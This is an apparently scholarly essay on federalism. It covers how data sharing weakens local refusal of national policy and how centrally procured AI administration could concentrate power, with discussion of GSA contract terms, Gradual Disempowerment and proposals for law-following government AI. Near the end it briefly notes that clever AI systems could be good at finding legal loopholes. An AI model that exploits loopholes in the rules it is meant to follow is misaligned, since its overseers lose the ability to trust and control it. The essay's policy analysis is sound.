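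In 2012 China's environment ministry began introducing automatic monitors that sent their readings straight to Beijing and to the public. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu compared the readings from 654 monitoring stations just before and just after each one switched to the new system, which happened on different dates. Changing the equipment would not change the actual pollution, so a jump in the readings would suggest that officials had been hiding some of it.

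Reported levels of PM10, small particles from smoke and dust, rose by 35 per cent immediately after the switch to automatic monitoring and stayed higher. Satellite measurements of haze showed no such jump. Better equipment may explain part of the increase, but the gap was larger in more polluted cities, whose leaders had more pollution to hide. Residents searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the switch, so the earlier false figures had probably kept some people from protecting themselves.

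Some local officials still tampered with the monitors. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an blocked monitors' air intakes with cotton yarn, and in 2018 a court convicted 16 people of tampering with monitors in the city of Linfen about a hundred times. But tampering with a monitor is much riskier than writing down a lower number, because it leaves physical evidence and odd readings that the central government can notice.

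In this case the bypass helped residents, but a similar system would have had mixed effects in the famine of 1959. A reliable record of the harvest would have stopped Yingjing's party secretary from reporting that a shrinking crop had doubled. It would also have exposed the grain that village leaders in Anhui hid to keep people alive.

### Fingerprints from American jails

In 2008, a programme called Secure Communities began automatically sending fingerprints from jails to immigration databases. Jails already sent prints to the FBI, and under the programme the FBI passed them on to the Department of Homeland Security.

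The department at first presented the programme as voluntary, as the law professor Bridget Fahey (2022) explains in *Data Federalism*. States signed agreements to supply fingerprints, and in return the department promised to concentrate on people with serious criminal records. Either side could leave with 30 days' notice. Illinois, New York, Massachusetts, San Francisco and Arlington County, Virginia, all tried to leave. In August 2011 the department ended all the agreements but kept the programme running. It argued that the states were still giving the fingerprints to the FBI willingly, and that federal agencies do not need a state's permission to share data with each other.

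A state could now avoid the programme only by sending the FBI no fingerprints. Its police would then have lost much of the shared criminal record system they used every day, and no state did this. By early 2013 the programme covered the whole country. Thomas Miles and Adam Cox used its gradual spread from county to county to test whether it reduced crime, and found no measurable effect.

The Obama administration dropped the name Secure Communities in 2014, but the fingerprints kept going to immigration authorities. Counties could no longer stop ICE from learning who was in their jails. ICE still needed sheriffs to hold people until it could take custody of them, so many counties refused its detainers instead.

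### Poland's postal election

Poland was due to elect a president on 10 May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The governing party, Law and Justice, wanted everyone to vote by post. Its candidate, President Andrzej Duda, was well ahead in the polls, and opponents said the party was rushing the vote to protect his lead. On 16 April the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, ordered the state post office to prepare the election, before parliament had passed the law that would allow it.

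The post office needed voters' names and addresses, and municipalities kept the voter lists. On 23 April it emailed local governments across the country to demand the lists. Some municipalities complied, but many mayors refused, arguing that no law in force let them hand over the lists for this purpose. However, the post office already had most of what it needed, because the digital affairs ministry had given it data on about 30 million adults from PESEL, the national population register.

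The mayors' refusal was public and well organised, but the ministry's transfer made it largely symbolic. The election still did not happen on 10 May, for other reasons. The opposition-controlled Senate held up the postal voting law for a month, and a small party in the governing coalition refused to support a May election, which left the government without a reliable majority. Poles voted in June and July instead, mostly at ordinary polling stations, and re-elected Duda.

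Polish courts later sided with the mayors. An administrative court ruled in September 2020 that Morawiecki's order was illegal, and in 2021 it ruled that the ministry should not have handed over the PESEL data. The country's highest administrative court upheld both rulings in 2024. In March 2025 the data protection authority fined the post office about 27 million złoty and the digital affairs minister 100,000 złoty. These decisions may discourage a future minister from handing over data in the same way, but the post office already had the data before the first ruling.

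### The dispute over American voter rolls

The United States has no national register like PESEL, so a state's refusal to share its voter roll is much more effective. In 2017 a commission set up by President Trump asked every state for the names, birth dates, party affiliations and partial Social Security numbers of its voters, about 200 million people in all. Many states refused, and Trump disbanded the commission.

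The Justice Department's campaign since 2025 has been more persistent. By early 2026 it had asked at least 47 states for their voter rolls and at least 11 had agreed, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for voting rights. The department sued many of the others. ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the first seven suits claimed the department needed the rolls to check whether states were following federal election laws. Judges answered that those laws require states to keep accurate lists but don't entitle the federal government to demand them.

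The next 19 suits to reach a ruling relied on Title III of the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which requires states to preserve election records and show them to the attorney general. Judges ruled that it covers documents voters submit, such as registration forms, but not lists the state compiles itself. They also pointed out that altering records covered by Title III is a crime, so if it covered voter rolls, states could not legally make the constant updates that other federal laws require. Trump had appointed eight of the judges in these 26 cases, so party loyalty does not explain the results.

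CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's effort to get Michigan's sensitive voter information* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a federal appeals court became the first to decide the question, ruling for Michigan. On 9 October a judge in Washington struck down the department's whole policy of collecting voter data. The State Democracy Research Initiative's *Tracker* (2026), which follows the lawsuits, reports that this ruling also affects states that had complied willingly.

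Data that a state has already handed over is harder to protect. Oklahoma settled its case in March 2026 by agreeing to supply its roll. In Nebraska, campaigners sued to stop a transfer, but the secretary of state sent the data while the case was pending, and the state's supreme court dismissed the suit because the transfer had already happened. A similar suit in South Carolina ended with the transfer going ahead under some privacy protections. Campaigners in Alaska are trying to undo a transfer. Even if they win, a court can order the department to delete its copy but can hardly check what officials learned from it.

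The federal government can't remove a voter or discard a ballot just because it has the data. In September 2026 the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to let it use an incomplete immigration database to start purges of state voter rolls (Knutson, *DOJ asks Supreme Court to let it use immigration database to purge state voter rolls*, 2026). The department would still have needed state officials to strike the names. The next month the administration suspected 20,000 California voters of not being citizens, but county staff held the ballots it wanted set aside (News From The States, *Trump loses appeals over California ballots, Homeland Security operations*, 2026).

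### Food aid and Medicaid records

States also run large benefit programmes with federal money, which gives the federal government a stronger claim to the records. In March 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to get "unfettered access to comprehensive data" from every state programme with federal funding. In *Data Privacy Federalism 3.0*, the law professor Paul Schwartz (2026) describes what happened to two of the largest programmes.

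About one American in eight receives federal food aid, and the states decide who qualifies. In 2025 the Department of Agriculture demanded that states hand over data on recipients, including their home addresses, Social Security numbers and immigration status. At least 27 states had complied by October. Twenty-two states sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in California blocked the department from withholding money. Late in the year the department announced that it would stop paying food aid funds to states that still refused, and the court blocked it again in February 2026.

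States had already given Medicaid data to the federal health department so that it could help run the programme. In 2025 the department passed the data to the Department of Homeland Security for immigration enforcement. Twenty states sued. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the government had not justified sharing sensitive medical information, but he let it share basic biographical, contact and location details.

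Schwartz counts both disputes as early successes for the states, which seems too generous in the Medicaid case. Immigration agents looking for someone need an address far more than a diagnosis, so the ruling let the government use much of what it wanted. The states did better over food aid partly because they still had the records when they went to court.

### Licence plates and ImmigrationOS

Local governments sometimes share data through a private company without realising who can see it. Thousands of police departments use Flock Safety cameras, which photograph passing cars and record their number plates. Many departments agreed to let others search their cameras to catch car thieves. *Data Sanctuaries* (Lee, 2026) recounts how police in Texas searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country in 2025 for a woman who had reportedly had an abortion. Some of the cameras were in states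 where abortion is legal. ICE also used such networks to look for immigrants, often by asking a friendly local officer to run the search.

In August 2025 Flock admitted that it had given federal immigration agencies direct access in trial programmes, and paused those programmes. Several cities have since restricted sharing or cancelled their contracts. The dispute has been mainly in city councils, because a city can switch off its cameras without a judge's approval if it dislikes how others use them. But it cannot control cameras in the next town, which record many of the same cars.

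ICE gets drivers' records by a similar route. The states own a private network called Nlets, which lets police in one state look up drivers in another. In November 2025 a group of Democratic members of Congress warned Democratic governors that ICE was using Nlets to search their states' records, and that the governors might not know it. A few states, including Massachusetts and Minnesota, had already limited ICE's access. Other states whose governors publicly opposed mass deportation had been helping ICE find people to deport because nobody had changed an old setting.

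Combining data from these sources makes it more useful. In April 2025 ICE gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to arrest, tracking who has left the country and managing deportations. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on a related Palantir tool called ELITE, which maps possible targets and estimates how likely each person is to be at a given address. Some of the addresses came from the federal health department, which runs Medicaid. ICE can use such a tool to plan raids in a city whose police refuse to share information with it.

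### Has data sharing emptied sanctuary policies?

Fahey was one of the first scholars to treat all these exchanges as a single subject. She argues that data is a form of government power, like money or police officers, except that a state can share its data and still have all of it. Data also becomes more valuable when combined with other data about the same person. Both properties encourage governments to pool their data. Federalism normally divides power between governments, but Fahey thinks pooling data multiplies it, because each government gains what the others know.

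These pools of records are huge, and Congress often has little involvement in them. The FBI's main crime database and the systems linked to it contain files on about 110 million people. When newspapers reported in 2019 that the FBI was running facial recognition searches on hundreds of millions of driving licence photographs, members of Congress from both parties were surprised. Officials had mostly arranged access through interagency agreements that few legislators had seen.

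Fahey also found that when state and city leaders refuse to cooperate, ICE may go to their staff instead. ICE's Atlanta office proposed joining local police at traffic checkpoints and searching the notes that officers write after stopping someone without arresting them. The office estimated that a medium-sized police department issued 250 to 400 traffic tickets a week. Even if a mayor bans cooperation, some officers may still help ICE because they think they are only helping a colleague.

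Nathan Lee goes further, arguing that data sharing has made sanctuary policies "largely meaningless". He compares them with the personal liberty laws of the northern states before the Civil War, when everyone could see whether a state withheld its magistrates and jails from slave catchers. A modern state, by contrast, may help immigration enforcement without knowing it, under an agreement that a previous government signed for another purpose. The data goes unused until a new administration finds a use for it. In 2025, for example, reporters revealed that Alameda County, California, had received more than $1 million from a federal programme that pays for jailing certain immigrants, although its sheriff had announced a policy of no contact with ICE.

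Lee is right about the mechanism but overstates its effect. ICE receives fingerprints from jails in every state, but in 2025 its arrest rate in Florida's jails was almost thirty times its rate in Oregon's. If data made local refusal meaningless, the rates should have been similar. ICE knew who was in Oregon's jails but still had to send officers to find people after their release. Better addresses would make those searches quicker, and so reduce the value of Oregon's refusal, but officers would still have to make the arrests.

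The comparison with the 1850s also makes past resistance look more successful than it was, since federal commissioners returned people to slavery without the states' help. Crowds made this expensive in Boston, and a database would not have dispersed them.

### Should the commandeering rule protect data?

Schwartz proposes extending the rule against commandeering to personal data, so that the federal government could not take state records for a new purpose without the state's agreement. He borrows a German legal term, *Zweckentfremdung*, for using data for a purpose other than the one the government collected it for. On this view, giving Medicaid addresses to immigration agents is much like using a state's police without the state's agreement.

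The Supreme Court left this question open in *Printz*, partly because the government had described requests for information as minor paperwork. Fahey replies that whether to share millions of people's records is one of the most important policy decisions a state can make. She also argues that data is a valuable asset, so seizing it resembles taking a state's land or money. Federal and state governments have usually exchanged data by agreement, which she says suggests that both thought consent was necessary. Robert Mikos, another law professor, argues more simply that state staff have to collect and send the information, so an order to provide it is also an order to them.

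Fahey argues that when Washington copies a state's files, the state loses control over how people use them, even though it keeps the originals. New York, for example, gave driving licences to immigrants without legal status and promised to keep their details confidential. If federal agents could demand the files, New York could no longer keep that promise, and immigrants would stop applying.

A harder problem for Schwartz is that the rule forbids the federal government to give orders to states, and in the Medicaid case it gave none. States had handed over the records years earlier, and one federal department later passed them to another. The Department of Homeland Security used the same reasoning to defend Secure Communities. Fahey's better argument relies on the Supreme Court's requirement that grant conditions be clear and not amount to compulsion. Nobody told states that sharing fingerprints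 to catch criminals would commit them to helping with deportations. A state that objected also risked losing access to a database its police could not do without, much like the threat to Medicaid money in *NFIB v. Sebelius*. But the Court has applied these principles only to money, and in *Reno v. Condon* it showed little sympathy for states' control over drivers' data.

There is also a case for letting the federal government demand some records. Congress passed Title III in 1960 because southern election officials were destroying or hiding the papers that showed how they kept Black people from voting. A rule that let every state withhold its records would have protected those officials too. Courts could make an exception for laws that enforce constitutional rights, since the Fifteenth Amendment gives Congress special power over racial discrimination in voting. The rule would need other exceptions,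 perhaps for epidemics, and a president could use each one to demand records it wasn't meant to cover.

Still, the states have good reason to want constitutional protection. Their victories over voter rolls depend mainly on federal statutes, and Chhabria criticised the Medicaid transfer as arbitrary under the law on agency procedure. Congress could change all of these laws. A constitutional rule would be harder to remove, but it would protect people's records only in states that want to withhold them.

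States can protect some information more reliably by never collecting it. Washington state passed a law that stopped local police from gathering immigration information. As a result, its counties could no longer qualify for the federal payments that Alameda County received, and the state set aside its own money to replace them. States can do this only with information they don't need, and they can't run Medicaid without knowing where patients live.

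## What changes when the national government buys and runs the AI

A national government that has copied a state's records still needs people to read applications, decide who qualifies and deal with complaints, and state and local staff do much of that work. Under centrally procured AI administration, AI systems would take over that work, and the national government would choose them, configure them and be able to change them, so it would no longer need the local staff's cooperation.

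Governments automated paperwork long before modern AI, but older programs could only apply fixed rules. Staff still had to read a doctor's letter or decide whether to believe an excuse. Language models can do this work too, and officials have most often quietly refused to comply when making such judgements.

### The levers in an AI contract

Most governments buy AI systems from companies, so their contracts determine who holds the main powers over those systems: choosing the model, writing its standing instructions, seeing the logs of what it did, changing it, and switching it off.

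The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, drafted standard terms for AI contracts early in 2026. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), shows how much control a national government might want. It would ban foreign systems and let the government test a supplier's system at any time, using tests it could keep secret. The government would own the standing instructions and the logs, and only the government could use any custom version of the model. The system would have to record the main steps between a question and its answer.

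Suppliers had to try to give the government 30 days to evaluate a major new version before they withdrew the old one. They had a week to report any change that weakened the system's safeguards. The government could use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and suspend it if it performed badly. The system "must not refuse" a task because of the supplier's own policies.

For a local official, control over the AI's instructions is the most important of these powers. Whoever writes them can change a policy in every office on the same day, without sending anyone an order that they could refuse. The logs matter too, because quiet refusal depends on nobody noticing, and the logs will make it easy to find a clerk who overrides the system forty times in a month.

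GSA later softened the terms. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June version dropped the sweeping licence and gave suppliers notice and a chance to fix problems before the government could end a contract for cause. The final terms, due to take effect on 19 October, included more changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). The early draft is therefore better evidence of what a government might ask for than of what the US government has.

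The Trump administration has already used its power to switch off an AI system. The Defense Department demanded to use Anthropic's AI model for "all lawful purposes". After the two sides fell out, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Judges have since disagreed about whether the government's measures against the company were legal.

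The dispute also showed that a supplier can refuse, but the government can then look for another company. When hundreds of counties refuse, it has to deal with each of them.

### One food aid decision under three arrangements

In some American states, county offices handle applications for federal food aid. Suppose the Department of Agriculture orders them to cut off any household that cannot document every member's immigration status within ten days. The order is probably illegal, but no court has ruled on it yet. A mother in a rural county has lost her son's birth certificate in a fire.

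If local staff handle an applicant's case, the caseworker can accept a letter from a hospital, allow the applicant another month, or leave the file at the bottom of the pile. A supervisor can tell the whole office to wait for a court ruling, and the governor can openly refuse to comply. The federal government can threaten to withhold money, but it has no staff to process the county's applications itself. The same freedom lets a caseworker who dislikes immigrants demand papers that no rule requires.

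Suppose the state has bought an AI system that reads the documents, interviews applicants by telephone and decides ordinary cases. Few caseworkers see the mother's file, so few can bend the rule for her. But the state agency writes the system's instructions, and it can leave out the ten-day rule. That would protect every family in the state at once. It would also give Washington a single official to pressure, and the next governor could quickly reverse the decision.

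Suppose an order would end aid for 1,000 families, and one caseworker in ten would quietly ignore it. If the caseworkers have similar caseloads, about 100 families keep their aid. If one state official decides for everyone, with the same one-in-ten chance of refusing, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 families keep their aid and a 90% chance that none do, though the average is still 100.

Under the last arrangement, the mother applies through a national system. The Department of Agriculture changes the system's instructions overnight, and her aid stops ten days later. The county may first learn of the rule when she comes in to complain. The governor can sue, help her appeal, or feed the family with the state's own money. None of these stops the decision, and feeding the family could be very expensive.

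| | Local staff | System the state buys | System the national government buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides ordinary cases | caseworkers | the state's system | the national system |
| Who can add the ten-day rule | the state and its offices | the state agency | the national agency |
| Who can see how it was applied | the local office | the state agency | the national agency |
| Who can refuse to apply it | caseworkers, supervisors, state leaders | a few senior state officials | nobody in the state |

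Federal law leaves the final decision on food aid to state or county public employees, so Congress would have to change the law before the national system could make that decision itself. A new law might not be needed if the national agency supplied a system that only prepared each case and recommended a decision for a county employee to approve.

In this version the employee could still refuse, but might not know when to. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that an official can keep the right to sign while the real judgement moves to whoever selects the records and drafts the decision. Niu draws on imperial China, where Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages past a slow civil service. Over time the eunuchs decided which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. A caseworker who approves sixty recommendations a day is in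 a position similar to the emperor's. If the summary leaves out the hospital's letter, the mother's case looks like any other case with a missing document.

Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where governments were more capable and more digital. Niu suspects that such governments hide their failures inside the administration, but they may also have fewer failures.

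### Why there might be fewer people to refuse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states have served their people reasonably well partly because they needed them. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers to fight, and it relies on officials and police, who could refuse an order. The paper compares a state run largely by AI to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes.

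No one has to plan this outcome. Governments would adopt AI because it is cheaper and faster, and because rival states are using it. Rulers would also find it easier to control than human officials. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if owners can control their AI systems, those systems "do not form independent power bases" and do not challenge authority out of conviction.

The argument relies on mechanisms and historical comparisons, not measurements. The comparison with oil states also has exceptions, such as Norway, which grew rich on oil and stayed democratic. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, though. If those institutions kept it democratic, a country that already has independent courts and elected governors may also be better protected against this effect of AI.

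In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the president would gain more control over the federal workforce. Presidents have struggled to control almost three million federal employees, who can delay an order, misread it, or not know what the president wants. Rozenshtein suggests training a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts and using it to check every memo in the government. The model would in effect give the president a position on matters the president had never considered, such as wetland permits. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them a way to resign.

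Rozenshtein also expects AI to weaken the discretion that comes from limited resources. Agencies can't pursue every violation, so they choose which ones to pursue, and legislators write harsh penalties on the assumption that officials will ignore minor cases. A system that found every person who had overstayed a visa would remove the excuse for choosing. He imagines immigration officers carrying out millions of directives from such a system, but this is the weakest part of his example because a longer list of names would not let ICE's officers make many more arrests.

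In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) replies that the greater change would come from information moving up to a single model that advises the president. He is concerned with foreign crises, but a model with data from every county could also show a president which offices were stalling.

In Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, Rozenshtein and other legal scholars explain why human employees sometimes resist. The law protects federal employees who refuse to break it, and a later administration could prosecute those who obey an illegal order. Employees also leak to the press. An AI system has no job to lose and no fear of prison, and its owners would design it to keep secrets.

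O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, accepts that human officials are sometimes wicked, but argues that each can do only limited harm, while one "unwaveringly obedient" AI system could do the work of a whole department. He proposes that Congress ban AI from the most dangerous government work, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, until it has approved a particular system by law. O'Keefe admits that this asks a lot of a gridlocked Congress. The approval requirement would also offer little protection when the president's party controls both houses and wants the system.

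Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about citizens in general, and the other works are mainly about a president's control of federal staff, so applying their arguments to governors, mayors and sheriffs is an inference. That inference depends on the claim that national governments tolerate local refusal mainly because replacing local staff costs too much, and AI could lower that cost.

The inference is weaker than the original argument in one respect. A president is already in charge of federal employees and can put an AI system in their offices, but a county clerk works for the county, and under *Printz* the federal government can't order the clerk to use one. It would have to take over the programme or persuade the county to accept the system, perhaps by making it a condition of a grant.

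### What the US government buys

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up from 1,757 the year before (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). About half of these, 1,818, were in operation or on trial (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). Some of the growth probably comes from better reporting. FedScoop found that NASA alone went from about 18 uses to 425.

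Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* classifies 54 per cent of the Justice Department's AI uses and 36 per cent of the Department of Homeland Security's as support for law enforcement. These counts are a poor measure of power, because a tool that summarises meetings and a tool that picks people to arrest each count as one use. They also cover only federal agencies, so they show little about how much state or county work AI has taken over.

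States have started to get access to AI through federal contracts. GSA announced an agreement with OpenAI that was due to start on 1 October 2026 and is open to state, local and tribal governments as well as federal agencies. It halves the price of using OpenAI's models and requires no minimum purchase. It runs until the end of 2028 and replaces a deal that covered only federal agencies, MeriTalk reported.

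A state that buys AI through a federal contract still writes its own instructions, so this case is much closer to the second arrangement in the food aid example than to the last. But GSA's terms also apply. The early draft of those terms required suppliers to try to keep their systems free of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" and to disclose whether they had adapted a system to rules other than the federal government's, which would seem to include state laws. Such terms could discourage a supplier from building what a particular state wants.

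The federal government has not claimed the power to choose the states' AI systems. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that called for Congress to override many state AI laws, but it exempted laws on "State government procurement and use of AI" from the proposal. The Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* concludes that state rules on police use of AI are safe. That seems too confident, because the exemption limits only what the administration will recommend. Congress can ignore it, and it does not stop an agency from attaching conditions to a grant.

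The same order told agencies to look for state AI laws to challenge and linked broadband money to states' AI rules. Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, call this "managed federalism", meaning that states keep their authority on paper but hesitate to use it. In Utah, an AI safety bill won unanimous support in committee but failed after federal officials and companies opposed it. In Arizona, Ko and Stroud had helped develop a proposal to label misleading AI-generated media, but lawmakers lost interest in it.

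Two stalled bills are weak evidence, since most bills fail, and both concerned private uses of AI. But FEMA has already tried to use grant conditions to make states use a federal system, the SAVE database. A similar condition could require a state to use a federal AI system to decide who stays on the voter roll.

### Germany and Brazil

German states mostly buy their own police software, but several have chosen the same supplier. Hesse's police began using a data analysis system from Palantir in 2017, and North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria followed. In 2022 Bavaria signed a framework contract that let other states and the federal police buy the software without a new tender. The federal interior ministry decided in 2023 not to use it. Baden-Württemberg signed its own contract with Palantir in 2025.

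Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2023 that Hesse's and Hamburg's laws on automated police data analysis were too permissive. The states could keep using such software, but only under narrower rules. So a national court limited how state police could use the software, even though no national agency had bought it for them.

Germany is also moving towards shared systems. Its constitution generally keeps federal and state administration separate, but a 2009 amendment allowed the two to run computer systems together, and a 2017 amendment let the federal parliament regulate online access to state services. A joint programme called P20 is replacing the police forces' many separate systems with common ones.

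The power to switch off a state's access to a shared police system could protect people. If an extremist interior minister took over one state's police, the other states would want to stop those police from searching everyone's records. But a federal minister with the same power could lock out a state that had done nothing wrong. Much depends on whether one ministry can cut off access alone or needs the other states' agreement, as Article 37 of Germany's Basic Law requires for federal coercion.

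Brazil's main welfare programme, Bolsa Família, has combined local staff and national software for about two decades. Municipal workers interview poor families and enter their details in a national register. The national ministry's system then selects the recipients, and a federal bank pays them directly. A mayor can register families slowly, but can't cut off a family for supporting a rival. Local politicians in Brazil have often traded favours for votes, so this limit benefits poor families. But a president who wanted to change who gets paid would also need very little help from mayors.

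Policing in Brazil is more divided. The justice ministry's Córtex system lets officers track cars across the country using number plate cameras, some of which belong to states and cities. Some states also have their own systems, such as the facial recognition that Bahia's police use to look for wanted people. A president can use Córtex to find a car in a state whose governor opposes him, but the governor still commands most of the police who could stop the car.

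### Work that still needs local people

An AI system can stop a payment by itself, but it can't arrest anyone. A national system might send a county jail an order to hold a man for ICE, but a jailer decides whether to release him, unless the county has also given up control of the locks. Local officials therefore stand to lose more of their power to resist in work that ends in a decision or a payment, such as benefits, licences and tax, than in work that someone has to do in person, such as making arrests.

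AI makes physical work more efficient, but less so than analysis. Rozenshtein cites a US military project in which 20 people using AI can do analysis that once took 2,000. AI would save much less labour for a team that spends half its day waiting outside a house. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to eventually automate much of the police and the army. If machines could make arrests, a president would no longer need sheriffs and would need few federal agents.

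Elections also depend on local people. In the dispute over California's mail ballots, a better AI system would have given the administration a better list of suspected noncitizens, but county staff would still have held the ballots.

State courts would still have their judges, but they may rule too late. The Lawfare article warns that AI lets a government act across the country before a court can stop it. In the food aid example, the mother might win her case after going two months without aid.

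Central control could also make court decisions easier to carry out. After *Brown*, judges had to force school boards to comply district by district. A judge who ruled against a national food aid system could restore every family's aid with one corrected instruction, if the government obeyed. The Lawfare article asks whether engineers could design government systems to follow court orders automatically. Such a design would be useful against a president who repeats an unlawful demand, as the current administration has done with its grant conditions.

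O'Keefe has argued for going further and building government systems that follow the law in general. Such a system might have treated Black voters in Mississippi better than the local registrars did, because it would have applied the same test to everyone. But it would also have enforced the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, whereas Massachusetts officials who found the law cruel could decline to help enforce it. O'Keefe acknowledges the related problem that clever systems would be good at finding loopholes.

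AI might strengthen small governments too. Under the OpenAI agreement, a county that can't afford a lawyer could pay a few dollars for a model to explain a threatening letter from the Justice Department and draft a reply. The Lawfare article raises the possibility that AI could give courts and Congress expertise to match the executive's, and counties need such help more than Congress does.

No one seems to have measured this effect on counties. It is also limited, because good advice does much less for a clerk whose work a national system has already taken over than for one who still has something to withhold, such as ballots or a jail cell.

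### Is AI decentralising China?

Wu's *Techno-Federalism* is the most direct challenge to the idea that AI centralises power. It argues that even in China, which has a very strong central government, AI is giving local governments and technology companies more influence, although the state keeps overall control.

China's central government sets targets for AI but lets local officials decide much of how to meet them, and judges those officials by results. Shenzhen focuses on getting products to market quickly, while Beijing's city government puts more weight on public services and security. Local courts have also bought or built their own systems. A court in Hangzhou used its system, which the provincial government had developed with a university, mainly for routine tasks in small civil cases. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen introduced a far more capable system from a local company, which analyzes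 past cases and recommends orders to the judge.

Wu thinks such courts come to depend on the companies that supply them. The companies control the software and its updates, and get access to government data. Online shopping platforms have gained influence too, because the courts often apply the platforms' own rules. Wu cites a study by Angela Zhang that found courts upheld these rules and the platforms' actions in more than 98 per cent of e-commerce cases from 2019 to 2021.

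This is good evidence that central plans don't determine how China uses AI, but much weaker evidence that local officials can refuse an order. A city that chooses its own court software has more say over how it meets Beijing's targets, but it still has to meet them. Wu acknowledges that other scholars see the automated courts as a way to limit judges' discretion. Much of the influence Wu describes goes to companies, which have little reason to protect residents from an unpopular policy.

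Local control of the software doesn't guarantee restraint either. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese local governments worked with the tech companies Alibaba and Tencent on apps that gave each person a coloured health code. A red code barred people from public places and trains. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned more than 1,300 people's codes red, many of them to stop bank customers from protesting about frozen savings. The city later punished five officials.

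Wu also observes that China's central authorities always had the authority to regulate local governments but lacked "the capacity". This may be the strongest reason to doubt that the decentralisation will last. Village elections lost much of their force once county governments had the capacity to supervise the villages, and AI could give Beijing a similar capacity to supervise cities.

### The same few suppliers

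A state that buys its own AI may still end up with the same system as its neighbours. According to Wu, about 50 companies in China were developing AI models, while a handful dominated in the United States. If most American states buy from two or three of those companies, a faulty update from one supplier could deny benefits to eligible families in thirty states in the same week.

A shared supplier could also link the decisions of states whose politics now lead them to act differently. California and Texas, for example, might well use the same model. If the supplier changed how the model handles immigration documents, both states' systems could change at the same time, whatever their governors thought. Nobody knows how much a shared model would increase the correlation between states' decisions.

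A president could pressure the states' AI supplier instead of the states themselves. The federal government is a very large customer, and the order to stop using Anthropic's technology showed other companies that they could lose its business in a dispute. A company that gave in might change its product for everyone, because maintaining a separate version for each state is expensive. The rule against commandeering would probably not prevent this, because the supplier is a private company.

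States can reduce this risk through their own contracts. They can require that they own the logs, test each new version before it replaces the old one, and can move their data to another supplier. GSA's early draft included all of these terms for the federal government, so states could copy much of the wording. A state could also run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own computers, so that the supplier could not change it or switch it off remotely. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, but that matters little for a task like checking a birth certificate.

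Financial incentives will push many states the other way. In 2025 Congress required states with high error rates in food aid to pay part of the benefits themselves, which gives states a good reason to buy whichever system makes the fewest mistakes. States will also be tempted to cut caseworkers to save on salaries. If a state has dismissed its caseworkers and has no backup system ready, it can't switch off an AI system it objects to without also stopping benefit payments.
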